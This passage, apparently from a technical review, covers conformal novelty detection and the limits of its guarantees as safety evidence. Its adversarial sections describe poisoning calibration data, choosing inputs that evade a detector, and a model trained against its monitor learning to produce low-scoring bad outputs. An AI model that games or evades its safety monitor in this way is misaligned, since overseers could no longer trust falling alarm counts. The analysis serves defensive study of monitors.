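At 1% contamination there are 30 contaminants, and 50 checks recover most of the lost power. At 5% there are 150, so 50 checks cannot find them all, but they still recover more than half of the lost power. Unchecked deletion has the highest power only because its false-alarm rate is too high, even though it uses the true number of contaminants. Using the 50 checks on a random sample gives a clean set too small to be useful.

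The gains are larger at stricter thresholds, where the top ranks matter more. At α = 0.01 and 5% contamination, Label-Trim produced an average relative increase in power of 79%, compared with 96% for a calibration set containing only inliers. Absolute power was still modest. With handwritten digits as the novel inputs, it rose from 13% to 28%, and would have reached 33% with an inlier-only set.

Results on three tabular data sets were similar. On Shuttle, where 75 of the 2,500 calibration inputs were contaminants, checking 40 to 50 inputs gave almost the same power as a clean calibration set. The false-alarm rate stayed under control with up to 15% contamination, and when the contaminants came only from the lower-scoring half of the novel inputs. With weaker detectors, fewer of the checked inputs were contaminants, and power was lower.

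All these tests used fixed thresholds. BH may well benefit more from Label-Trim than fixed thresholds do, because it depends heavily on the highest calibration scores, which are the ones Label-Trim checks. If the checks remove every contaminant, the usual FDR guarantee applies, but Bashari, Sesia and Romano do not prove a guarantee for a partly cleaned set.

### Contaminated training data

Contaminants in the training data leave the p-values valid but make the score worse. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time-series anomalies, explains that a model trained on contaminated data learns to treat anomalies resembling the contaminants as normal, so it misses more of them. *Beyond Clean Training Data* (Li, Kang and Kim, 2025) says that nearly all out-of-distribution detectors assume clean training data, which is rare in real applications.

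The effect varies between detectors. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* replaced 16% of the normal training images in three collections of industrial images with images of defects. Five of the six detectors lost three to five AUROC points out of 100, while the weakest gained seven. These averages are weak evidence of power at the low false-alarm rates that BH needs.

In the Label-Trim experiments, every method used the same detector, trained on data as contaminated as the calibration set, so the power in the "inliers only" row already includes this loss.

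Deleting suspicious inputs without checking them is much safer in the training data than in the calibration set. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs. They compare each training input with its reconstruction early in training and delete every input that looks suspicious. If this removes some rare inliers, similar inliers may get higher scores, both in the calibration set and among new inputs. The false-alarm rate therefore stays correct, as long as the bank does not apply the same filter to the calibration set.

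### Deliberate contamination

An adversary may have planted some of the contaminants. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers an adversary who can change a limited part of the training and calibration data to shrink or inflate a model's prediction sets. An adversary could similarly try to make a novelty detector raise false alarms or miss later novel inputs.

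Adding calibration inputs is a very effective way to hide novel inputs. If 20 inputs are added to a calibration set of 1,000 and outscore all the others, a detector with a p-value threshold of 0.02 can no longer flag anything that scores below them. Adding inputs raises the false-alarm rate only by the small factor above, even if the added inputs have low scores. Removing or replacing the highest-scoring inliers, however, causes many false alarms, for the same reason that unchecked trimming does.

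If the adversary altered at most k of the n calibration inputs, each p-value is wrong by at most k/(n + 1). Adding this amount to every p-value restores the limit on false alarms. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) develops a related worst-case correction for prediction sets. Correcting the p-values this way can greatly weaken detection. With k = 20 and n = 1,000, the smallest possible corrected p-value is about 0.021, so a detector with a threshold of 0.02 never raises an alarm.

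Checking the highest-scoring calibration inputs is a better defence against that adversary, because an added input can raise a fraud's p-value only if it scores at least as high as the fraud. This check does not protect the training data, which an adversary could alter so that the model gives the fraud a low score.

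## When ordinary inputs in deployment differ from the calibration data

Even a perfectly clean calibration set describes only the period in which the bank collected it. Legitimate payments can later change for harmless reasons, such as Christmas, new branches in another country, or customers moving from shops to websites. In a factory, the change might be a new camera. The new ordinary inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so the false-alarm rate can rise or fall.

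### How far a small shift moves the false-alarm rate

Suppose calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, the calibration set is very large, and the scores of ordinary inputs later shift by a fraction of a standard deviation. The table gives the resulting false-alarm rates at two p-value thresholds.

| Shift in ordinary scores (standard deviations) | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.0001 |
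|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 0.001% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 0.06% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 0.33% |

An upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false-alarm rate by nine at the first threshold and by 33 at the second. The shift affects BH most because BH often uses very small thresholds. In a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs at α = 0.10, one p-value of 0.0001 or less is enough to raise an alarm, so after this shift BH would raise an alarm in at least 96% of batches instead of 10%.

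Downward shifts in the scores reduce false alarms but can also hide novel inputs. If a dimmer camera lowers every score by one standard deviation, novel inputs that used to score three standard deviations above ordinary ones on average are now flagged at the 0.01 threshold only 37% of the time, down from 75%.

The bank cannot detect this change from a single p-value. A p-value of 0.005 means that an input's score is in about the top 0.5% of the calibration scores, whether one ordinary input in 200 now scores that high or one in 17. Over many inputs, the bank would notice more small p-values than expected, but a wave of fraud would also produce them.

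A change in the mix of inputs can change the false-alarm rate, even if each type of input stays the same. Suppose 10% of calibration payments were made online, and a threshold of 0.01 flags 8% of those and about 0.2% of shop payments. The false-alarm rate rises to about 4.1% if half of all legitimate payments are online, and falls to about 0.2% if none are.

### Whether these alarms are errors

Under the strict definition of an inlier, the extra alarms are correct. If every legitimate payment now comes from a changed distribution, the batch contains no inliers, so the FDR is zero however many legitimate payments the bank flags.

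This null hypothesis may suit an engineer who wants to know that a camera has changed, but a fraud investigator needs one that permits harmless change. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) use the null hypothesis that an input comes from a distribution Q, which differs from the calibration distribution P in a specified way. For example, a bank might have deliberately included extra women in its reference data, so that the ordinary payments it now tests have a different gender balance. Another version of the null hypothesis lets the distribution of some features change freely, provided the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. The share of online payments could then rise without making online payments novel, but a change in what customers buy online would still count as novel.

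The bank must decide which changes to permit before it looks at the alarms. Otherwise it could dismiss any inconvenient alarm as a harmless change.

### Weighted conformal p-values

If the bank knows how the ordinary inputs have changed, it can correct the p-values using the likelihood ratio w = dQ/dP. This ratio is how many times as common an input is among ordinary inputs in deployment as in the calibration data. In the example, w is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an online payment and 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a shop payment. A change confined to observed features is called covariate shift. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the correction for prediction intervals in 2019.

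The correction extends the rank argument. Pool the new inlier with the calibration inputs and hide which is which. If all of them came from P, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Since the new one came from Q, the probability is proportional to w, so an online payment is nine times as likely to be the new input as a shop payment. The weighted p-value is therefore the share of the pool's total weight that belongs to inputs scoring at least as high as the new one:

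p = (w(X) + sum of w(Zᵢ) over calibration inputs with Sᵢ ≥ S) / (w(X) + sum of all w(Zᵢ)).

Here X is the new input, with score S, and the Zᵢ are the calibration inputs.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration payments are online and the other 900 are shop payments. A new online payment scores below eight of the online payments and two of the shop payments, so its ordinary p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011. If online payments have a weight of 5 and shop payments a weight of 0.56, its weighted p-value is (9 × 5 + 2 × 0.56)/(101 × 5 + 900 × 0.56), or about 0.046, which reflects how common such scores have become.

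Weighting makes novel inputs harder to catch when they belong to a type that has become more common, because the smallest p-value an input can have is now its own weight divided by the total weight. For an online payment, this is 5/1,005, or about 0.005, five times the ordinary minimum. In a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.10, BH could flag an online payment only if it flagged at least 50 inputs in all, compared with ten for unweighted p-values.

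### Why BH loses its guarantee

Ordinary conformal p-values tend to be small together, which suits BH. With weights, the same calibration set can make one p-value smaller and another larger. For example, suppose there are 100 calibration inputs, most with weight 1 and a few with weight 10. Test inputs A and B each have weight 1. Both score below the same four weight-1 calibration inputs, and all the weight-10 inputs score above A and below B.

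| Heavy inputs in the calibration set | p-value of A | p-value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Without the heavily weighted calibration inputs, far less weight lies above A, so A's p-value falls. The weight above B stays the same, but the total weight shrinks, so B's p-value rises. Jin and Candès proved that weighted p-values can lack the PRDS property for this reason, and found that the property is most likely to fail when heavily weighted calibration inputs have high scores.

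They also proved that BH keeps the FDR within its limit in large samples if the weights are bounded, and the FDR stayed within the limit in all their experiments. *Almost Controlled* established a modest excess for finite samples. In a related selection problem with 80 calibration inputs and a target of 0.10, the FDR was 13.6% above the target, though the largest weight was 137 times the smallest. For a batch containing only inliers, the proven example has an FDR of 0.80021 at a target of 0.8.

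The same paper gives a rule of thumb for the excess as a fraction of α, which is at most

0.17 × √(Bm/(nα)),

where B is the largest weight divided by the smallest. This covered every bad case that a numerical search found with B below n/10. For the online payments, B is 9, so with batches of 100 and 10,000 calibration inputs the FDR could be about 0.116 instead of 0.10. The proved bound is much looser. It limits the excess to 30% in batches of 100 only when n is at least about 38,000 times B, or 340,000 in this example.

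### Weighted conformalized selection

Jin and Candès restore an exact guarantee with a variant of conditional calibration, the technique that Liang and colleagues used for integrative p-values. All the p-values are now weighted. As before, Rⱼ is the number of alarms BH would raise if test input j joined the calibration inputs and had a p-value of zero. Input j goes on a provisional list if its p-value is at most αRⱼ/m. Because Rⱼ still does not depend on which member of an inlier's pool is the test input, the FDR limit is again π0α.

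In a slightly different pruning step, the method draws a single random number ξ between 0 and 1 for the whole batch. It then finds the largest r for which at least r inputs on the list have ξRⱼ ≤ r, and flags those inputs. The user can instead draw a separate random number for each input, or set ξ to 1 to avoid randomness.

The theorem requires exact weights and independent inputs, including the novel ones, whereas unweighted conformal BH does not require the novel inputs to be independent. Lee and colleagues extend their full conformal e-values to a known shift, again with FDR control in finite samples.

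The choice between BH and weighted conformalized selection may matter little in practice. Jin and Candès compared the two methods on records of about 3,700 marketing calls by a bank and found that they disagreed on at most five calls.

### When the weights are estimates

Users rarely know the weights exactly. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to distinguish ordinary deployment inputs from calibration inputs, and convert its output into a likelihood ratio. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight is too high or too low. If the bank fits the weights on separate data, Jin and Candès show that the FDR is at most

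α × E[γ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1)/m)].

In a large batch, this limit is close to α times the average of γ². γ is squared because an error can make one input's weight too large while making the others too small. With α = 0.10, errors of up to 20% raise the limit to about 0.144, and errors of up to a factor of two raise it to about 0.40. The limit depends on the largest error for any input, including rare inputs for which the bank has little data to check the estimate.

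The classifier also needs deployment inputs that are known to be ordinary. Suppose the bank uses unlabelled payments instead, and a gang adds 100 fraudulent online payments to 900 legitimate payments, of which 90 are online. Online payments now make up 19% instead of 10%, so the estimated weight for every online payment is 1.9 when it should be 1. The higher weight raises the p-values of suspicious online payments, which makes the gang's payments harder to detect.

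### Ordinary inputs with no counterpart

Reweighting can make rare calibration inputs count for more, but it cannot supply missing ones. Suppose 5% of legitimate payments now come from a wearable device that did not exist when the bank collected its calibration data. The likelihood ratio for these payments is infinite. As w(X) grows, the weighted p-value approaches 1, so the detector could never flag such a payment, whether honest or fraudulent. If a classifier gives the payment a finite weight instead, the p-value compares it with other kinds of payment, and the false-alarm rate for honest users of the device could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The bank needs new calibration data from the device.

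As the overlap shrinks, a few inputs account for most of the total weight, which causes problems well before the overlap disappears. A common measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 360 for the 1,000 payments in the example above.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the loss of power in simulations with exact weights. The densities of ordinary inputs in calibration and deployment overlapped by half (a shared mass of 0.5). Each batch had 1,000 inputs, including 50 novel ones that scored three standard deviations higher on average, and α was 0.10. The table compares the power of weighted conformalized selection with its power when the calibration inputs come directly from deployment.

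| Calibration inputs | Power with reweighting | Power with calibration data from deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.232 | 0.559 |
| 5,000 | 0.454 | 0.610 |

With 1,000 reweighted inputs, more than half of the simulated batches had no true detections. This is probably in large part because pruning uses a single random number, which can discard the whole provisional list. But the alternatives did worse in a second version of the simulation, where power was 0.168 with one random number, 0.035 with separate ones and 0.000 with none.

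In that second version, the feature that changed had no effect on the scores, so unweighted BH would have been valid and reweighting reduced power unnecessarily. This suggests checking whether a change affects the scores of ordinary inputs before correcting for it. Overlap also does not fully predict power, because the two versions had the same overlap and effective sample size.

On the eight ADBench data sets, how well unweighted BH performed depended on the strength of the shift. With a mild shift and 2,000 calibration inputs, median power was 0.099 for unweighted BH, 0.081 with exact weights and 0.052 with estimated weights. Unweighted BH clearly exceeded its FDR target in only five of 360 settings. Under a stronger shift, with a median shared mass of 0.44 and 1,000 calibration inputs, its median FDR was 2.48 times the target, and it clearly exceeded the target for 15 of 24 combinations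 of data set and detector. A user facing a mild shift could reasonably leave the p-values unweighted, though FDR control would not be guaranteed.

### Inputs correlated in time

Neighbouring readings from a sensor are usually alike, so even a stream with a stable distribution may not be exchangeable. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between one reading and the next. With a very large calibration set, a p-value threshold of 0.01 still flags 1% of ordinary readings in the long run. But after one false alarm, the next reading triggers another more than half the time, so five alarms in a row are much weaker evidence of novelty than five independent alarms would be.

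A short calibration period is also a problem because a thousand consecutive readings may cover only a few independent episodes. Their highest scores are then a poor guide to next month's, as with the frames from 100 videos discussed earlier.

### Deciding about each input as it arrives

Since BH needs the whole series of p-values, as *FDR Control for Online Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out, a stream calls for online rules, which set a threshold for each input using only earlier results. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, describe a standard one, LORD++, which keeps this estimate of the share of false alarms at or below α:

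(sum of all thresholds so far) / (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none).

Each test uses up part of a budget, and each alarm adds to it. While the stream is quiet, the thresholds shrink.

With conformal p-values, the shrinking thresholds can permanently prevent the detector from raising an alarm. Before the first alarm, the thresholds sum to at most α. If α is 0.10 and there are 999 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.001, so at most the first 100 thresholds are high enough to allow an alarm. If none of the first 100 inputs raises an alarm, no later input can. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* proposes rules intended to keep power high when novelty is extremely rare, but no input can raise an alarm when the threshold is below the smallest possible p-value.

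LORD++ requires each inlier's p-value to be valid whatever happened earlier in the stream. A fixed calibration set also violates this assumption, because sharing the set makes the p-values dependent. *CAP* (2024) recommends calibration-conditional p-values, which restore the FDR guarantee with probability 1 − δ. But with 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0046, so LORD++ could stop flagging anything after 21 inputs. Other rules exist for PRDS p-values and for e-values with any dependence.

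Lu and colleagues instead add every confirmed inlier to the calibration set before testing the next input. This makes the inliers' p-values independent, because a new inlier's rank among all earlier ones gives no information about how the earlier ones were ordered. Their method also returns the budget used on inputs later confirmed as novel.

They prove a limit on the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms (where having no alarms counts as one). This ratio is close to the share of false alarms an investigator sees over a long deployment, but a limit on the FDR itself remains unproved. The independence result also requires someone to learn the true label of every input, flagged or not, before the next one arrives. A bank that learns of fraud weeks later, or checks only the payments it flags, cannot meet this condition.

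### Recalibrating on recent data

A simpler way to adapt to changing inputs is to calibrate on the most recent ones. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) uses a fixed-size calibration set that slides along the stream. Its validity result assumes an exchangeable stream, so it does not cover the drift that the sliding window is meant to handle.

The window can also cause the detector to miss novelty that develops slowly. Suppose a bearing wears out so gradually that its average score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and the detector compares each day's readings with those of the previous 30 days. Today's readings are on average only 0.155 standard deviations above the window's, so a p-value threshold of 0.01 flags about 1.5% of them. After 300 days the average score is three standard deviations above where it began, but the detector still flags only 1.5%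 of readings, compared with 75% if the calibration set had been frozen on the first day.

A frozen set would react the same way to 300 days of harmless seasonal change, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish that change from wear. Using both sets at least shows when they disagree, and a person can then examine some recent inputs to decide which explanation is right. Shorter windows adapt faster, but they raise the smallest possible p-value and give wear even less time to show.

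### Testing exchangeability itself

The user can also test directly whether the stream has changed by ranking each new input among all earlier ones, flagged or not, and breaking ties at random. If the whole stream is exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform. Vovk and colleagues used this fact in 2003 to build a betting game, now called a conformal test martingale. Hennhöfer and colleagues present such martingales as tools for detecting change points.

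One test of exchangeability starts with one unit of capital and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) after each input, where p is that input's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are uniform, the factor averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Reaching 100 is therefore strong evidence against exchangeability, and the user can check the capital after every input without weakening the guarantee.

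If scores shift up by one standard deviation after a long stable period, the capital typically grows by a factor of about 1.5 per input. Starting from one unit, it would reach 100 after about 11 inputs. But the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary input, even though the game is fair. After 100 ordinary inputs, it is typically a few billionths of a unit, and it must recover that loss before it can reach 100.

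Starting a new one-unit bet at every input solves this problem. If the user raises an alarm when the combined capital reaches 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 inputs, because the expected combined capital grows by only one unit per input. However, false alarms will eventually occur, whereas the single bet has a 99% chance of never causing one.

A martingale tests whether a stream is exchangeable, rather than whether individual inputs are novel. A stream in which 2% of payments are fraudulent at random, month after month, is exchangeable, so the martingale's capital should not grow. If it does, something has changed, but the cause could be Christmas shopping or a fraud gang, and someone has to inspect recent inputs to find out. If they are ordinary, the inspected inputs can become part of a new calibration set, which gave much higher power than reweighting the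 old one in Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations.

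## What these guarantees can support in a safety argument

When a camera guides an aircraft to a runway, or a robot works near people, a missed novel input can cause an injury, so the operator has to show beforehand that this is unlikely enough. The usual argument has two parts. For familiar inputs, tests show that the system rarely makes dangerous errors. For unfamiliar inputs, a monitor raises an alarm and the system switches to something safer, such as a human pilot.

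A short formula shows what the monitor has to contribute. If flagged inputs cause no harm, the probability that an input causes harm is at most

(1 − π)h₀ + πβh₁,

where π is the prevalence of novel inputs, h₀ is the probability that an inlier causes harm, β is the monitor's miss rate, and h₁ is the probability that a missed novel input causes harm. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, an inlier causes harm one time in 10,000, and a missed novel input does so one time in ten. With a miss rate of 5%, about 149 inputs in a million cause harm. With a miss rate of 90%, about 999 do.

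Testing on familiar inputs gives an estimate of h₀. The conformal guarantee limits how many inliers the monitor flags, but the formula does not include that quantity, and the guarantee does not constrain β.

### Guarantees offered as safety evidence

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor computes a failure score at every moment of a run and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. This threshold is the average score of successful calibration runs at that moment plus a margin. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the margin limits the chance that it sets off an alarm. The calibration uses no failed runs, so measuring how many failures the monitor catches requires testing it on failed runs.

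*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses the dangerous error more directly. Its monitor estimates physical quantities, such as distances and speeds, from camera images. Conformal prediction uses the monitor's errors on calibration data with known true values to compute "certified lower bounds", which limit how often the monitor overstates a safety margin. The bounds apply only to situations exchangeable with the calibration data, so detecting scenes unlike any in that data would still require a novelty detector.

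*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model, nearest-neighbour classification and conformal prediction to warn test pilots before a flight becomes unsafe. It presents the monitor as a proof of concept.

Monitors for language models can have the same gap as the robot monitor. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* defines a false alarm as an alarm on a safe sequence, so limiting false alarms does not limit how much unsafe text passes. In their experiment on malicious prompts, Lee and colleagues also counted how many of the prompts the procedure detected, which is the figure a safety argument needs.

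In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works with people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set the objective that a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution specified in its design. For images, EASA suggests out-of-distribution detectors. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA asks for a conservative estimate of the probability of each type of failure. The monitoring objective does not set a maximum miss rate, but missing a novel input is one way a monitor can fail, so a conservative estimate of the miss rate would fit EASA's approach.

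The concept paper is not binding, and EASA said it would initially exclude machine learning from the most critical functions. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A proposed new issue of the concept paper (2026) also covers operations where the human user may be remote or absent. A monitor in such a system cannot always hand control to someone on board, so the safety argument also has to show that the monitor's fallback is safe.

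Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, report that certification guidance includes a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. For medical devices, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of regulators, lists operations and monitoring as a step in the life cycle. A conformal test can provide evidence that inputs do not match the reference data, but a lack of alarms does not establish that they match.

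### A runway detector and its monitors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measured how monitoring affects a system's errors. Its monitors are not conformal, but the results help us judge what any novelty detector can add to a safety argument.

They trained a small neural network to find the runway in simulated landing images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway. One monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images, and rejected any image with an extreme value. They then repeated the test with artificially degraded images. The table gives this monitor's results, calculated from their figures.

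| Test images | Rejected by the monitor | Network wrong on rejected images | Network wrong on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 19.4% | 31% | 41% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 99.8% | 32% | 0% |

On undegraded images, the monitor made almost no difference to how reliable the network was on the images it accepted. The monitor rejected medium-blurred images no more often than undegraded ones, although the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate. It rejected nearly every image with mild noise, including many that the network would have handled correctly.

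### Six misreadings

With a p-value threshold of 0.05, the monitor flags at most 5% of inliers, on average over calibration sets. This does not imply that it catches 95% of novel inputs. Supporting that claim would also require a miss rate measured on novel inputs that are representative of future ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* comes close to this misreading when it attributes excessive false alarms and missed detections to a badly calibrated threshold and offers conformal prediction as the remedy. Calibration on successful runs controls only the false alarms.

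When an input is not flagged, the procedure did not find enough evidence to call it novel. Concluding that the input is familiar and therefore safe requires two more premises, that the monitor misses few novel inputs and that the system rarely errs on familiar ones. Both failed in the runway results. The monitor missed blurred images, and the network was wrong on about a fifth of the undegraded images that the monitor accepted. EASA's monitoring objective could encourage readers to treat unflagged inputs as safe, because it refers to boundaries within which the system's "performance is guaranteed". EASA warns elsewhere in the same paper that estimated model errors are averages.

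The third misreading is "At most 10% of our alarms are false." BH limits the share of false alarms per batch, averaged over calibration sets and batches, and counts a batch without alarms as zero. The sentence would be roughly true over a long deployment if the calibration set were not an unlucky one and the share of false alarms were nearly the same in every batch, for example because each batch contained many detectable novel inputs. Hennhöfer and colleagues informally describe the FDR as "false alarms / total alarms". That helps explain the idea, but it should not go into a safety argument, since 99 of 109 alarms were false in the earlier example of pooled batches.

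The method is distribution-free, meaning that it does not assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but it does assume that inliers are exchangeable with the calibration inputs. This assumption can be hard to meet. In the runway data, for example, Dario and colleagues had 7,868 images for training and validation, but these came from only 27 runways, and images of the same runway are very similar. They therefore kept each runway's images together when they split the data.

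A conformal monitor for new runways would likewise have to treat runways as the units. Even if calibration used one image from each of the 27 runways, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/28, or about 0.036. In a batch of 100 images at α = 0.10, BH would then flag either no images or at least 36.

The guarantee holds only on average over the reference population, not for each input or each group, as the example of night-shift workers showed. A guarantee for each individual input would need much stronger assumptions.

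The most important group for a safety monitor may be the unsafe situations. Suppose a camera-based monitor gives a "certified" lower bound on the distance to an obstacle, meaning that the bound is correct in at least 95% of situations, and suppose 1% of situations are unsafe. The bound could be wrong in every unsafe situation and still meet the guarantee, because it could be correct in the other 99%.

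The last misreading is "Novel means dangerous". A flag shows only that an input is unusual compared with the reference data. To call the input dangerous, the user also needs evidence that the system errs more often on flagged inputs. The misreading appears in the reasoning behind the runway monitor, where Dario and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy on images with extreme values because it saw few or no such images in training. But the network was right on 68% of the mildly noisy images that the monitor rejected. On undegraded images, its error rate was nearly the same whether the monitor rejected them or not.

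A second monitor, which examined the network's internal features, was better than the first at finding errors on undegraded images. It rejected 10.6% of these images, and the network was wrong on 38% of the rejected ones. But under heavy noise it caught only 6% of the errors, while the first monitor caught them all by rejecting every image. The two monitors therefore complement each other, but each rejects many usable images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is too low for safety-critical use.

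### Inputs chosen to evade the monitor

An attacker who sends fraudulent payments usually doesn't affect legitimate ones. The legitimate payments then stay exchangeable with the calibration set, so a fixed p-value threshold still flags the promised share of them. But the attacker can greatly reduce the detector's power to catch fraud.

Suppose fraudulent payments score three standard deviations higher than legitimate ones on average, so that, as in earlier examples, a threshold of 0.01 catches 75% of them. If the attacker has a copy of the detector, they can prepare ten independent versions of each payment and send the one with the lowest score. The detector then catches a payment only if it would flag all ten versions, so its power falls to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Without a copy, the attacker would have to try versions on the live system and would set off three alarms on average before one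 got through, which gives the bank a chance to respond.

A miss rate measured on past fraud does not apply to this attacker, because the new payments are not exchangeable with the old ones. The bank could instead measure how often testers succeed when they try to evade the detector. The result would apply to attackers with knowledge and resources similar to the testers', but a more capable attacker might succeed more often.

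The FDR guarantee is more fragile than that of a fixed threshold because BH's decision about each input depends on the other inputs in the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach assume that novel inputs are independent of the calibration data and of the inliers in the batch, though they may depend on one another. An attacker who can see the inliers' p-values before acting violates this assumption.

For example, a batch might contain 100 inliers and 100 inputs from the attacker, with α = 0.10 and a very large calibration set. The BH limit for a list of k inputs is then 0.0005k. The attacker finds the smallest inlier p-value, sends just enough obviously novel inputs to raise the limit to that value, and makes the rest look ordinary. If the attacker has enough inputs to do this, BH always flags at least one inlier. The FDR rises to at least about 15%, above the 5% maximum that the theorem guarantees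 when half the batch is novel. Few attackers would have this much information, but one who did could use it to waste investigators' time.

A system that adapts to its own monitor causes a different problem, because its ordinary outputs may change too. If developers train a model to avoid outputs that raise alarms, it may learn to behave better, or it may learn to produce bad outputs that get low scores. The number of alarms falls in both cases, so the developers can no longer treat that fall as evidence of safety. The scores of ordinary outputs may also fall, so the false-alarm rate could drop below its limit while the miss rate rises. The developers need evidence from sources that the training did not optimise against, such as random inspections of unflagged outputs or a second monitor kept out of training.

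People also change their behavior in response to warnings. A test pilot who heeds a warning will fly differently afterwards, so the rest of the flight may not be exchangeable with calibration flights that had no warnings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* suggests adding models of how people react to its monitor.

Some work on monitoring relies on other safeguards against attackers. The German specification by Weimer, Meyer-Vitali and colleagues (2025), in *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems*, concerns non-adversarial loss of performance. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial attacks, which alter an input imperceptibly to mislead a model, as a source of errors on in-distribution inputs. They assign these errors to monitors of the model's own behaviour rather than to a novelty detector.

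### What the guarantee does contribute

Limiting false alarms can itself make a system safer, because the fallback may carry risks. A pilot who has to abandon a landing faces some danger, and so does a driver who suddenly has to take control. If f is the false-alarm rate and g is the probability that an unnecessary fallback causes harm, false alarms add (1 − π)fg to the probability of harm.

Suppose an unnecessary fallback causes harm one time in 1,000, and 1% of inputs are novel as before. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms add about 10 harmful events per million inputs. At 19%, close to the share of undegraded images that the runway monitor rejected, they add about 188, which is more than the 149 from all other causes in the earlier example with a 5% miss rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can also cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

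A conformal threshold is also easy to audit. An inspector who has the calibration scores, the test scores and α can recompute every decision without understanding the neural network that produced the scores. The inspector still has to check where the calibration inputs came from and whether anyone used them in training. In its concept paper, EASA also asks for systems to record their monitoring results, which would help an inspector compare alarms with later events.

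P-values put detectors on a common scale. Raw scores are not comparable when one detector measures distances and another probabilities, but Novello and colleagues point out that a p-value has the same interpretation whichever score it comes from. A regulator can therefore set the same false-alarm rate for two detectors and compare how many novel inputs each misses.

Conformal methods can provide the conservative estimates that certification calls for, such as the corrected false-alarm rate behind Novello and colleagues' conformal AUROC. That rate covers only false alarms, so the applicant also needs an upper limit on the miss rate for each kind of novelty. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is at most one in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 independent novel inputs with no misses.

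### A claim that can be checked

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read chest X-rays of adults, and a novelty detector sends unusual images to a radiologist first. The hospital could make the following claim, with invented figures:

> The reference population is adults who have a chest X-ray on either of the hospital's two scanners. The calibration set contains n = 12,000 X-rays, one per patient, from 1 January to 30 June 2026. Nobody used them to train or choose the score. Each day, the detector tests a batch of m = 200 X-rays from different patients, using BH at α = 0.10 on Simes-adjusted p-values with δ = 0.05. We assume that ordinary X-rays are independent and still come from the reference population. With 95% confidence over the choice of calibration set, the expected share of a day's alarms that are false is then at most 10%, counting a day without alarms as zero. The table below gives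 limits on the miss rate for three kinds of novelty. These limits apply to future cases like those we tested. We make no claim about other kinds of novelty, deliberate attempts to evade the detector, or the accuracy of the model on unflagged X-rays. This claim expires on 30 June 2027. We will withdraw it earlier if we change a scanner, its software or the score, or if a batch exceeds 200 X-rays. We will also withdraw it if a test of exchangeability raises an alarm that we cannot explain as novel inputs, if every alarm is false on 12 or more of any 60 days chosen in advance for review, or if our monthly inspection of 300 random unflagged X-rays finds a kind of novelty that we have not tested.

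| Kind of novelty | X-rays tested | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from another type of scanner | 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Images of children | 300 | 60 | 25% |
| A rare disease absent from the reference data | 40 | 31 | 88% |

The hospital needs 12,000 calibration X-rays because the Simes-adjusted p-values are stricter. With this many, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.000499, just below the BH limit of 0.0005 for a single alarm. An X-ray that scores higher than the whole calibration set therefore raises an alarm whatever else is in the batch. With 10,000 calibration X-rays, it could not raise an alarm by itself.

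This also makes misses easier to measure. The hospital counts a test X-ray as caught only if it scores higher than all 12,000 calibration X-rays. BH may catch some others when several novel images arrive together, but the limits in the table do not rely on that. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 85% confident that all three are correct.

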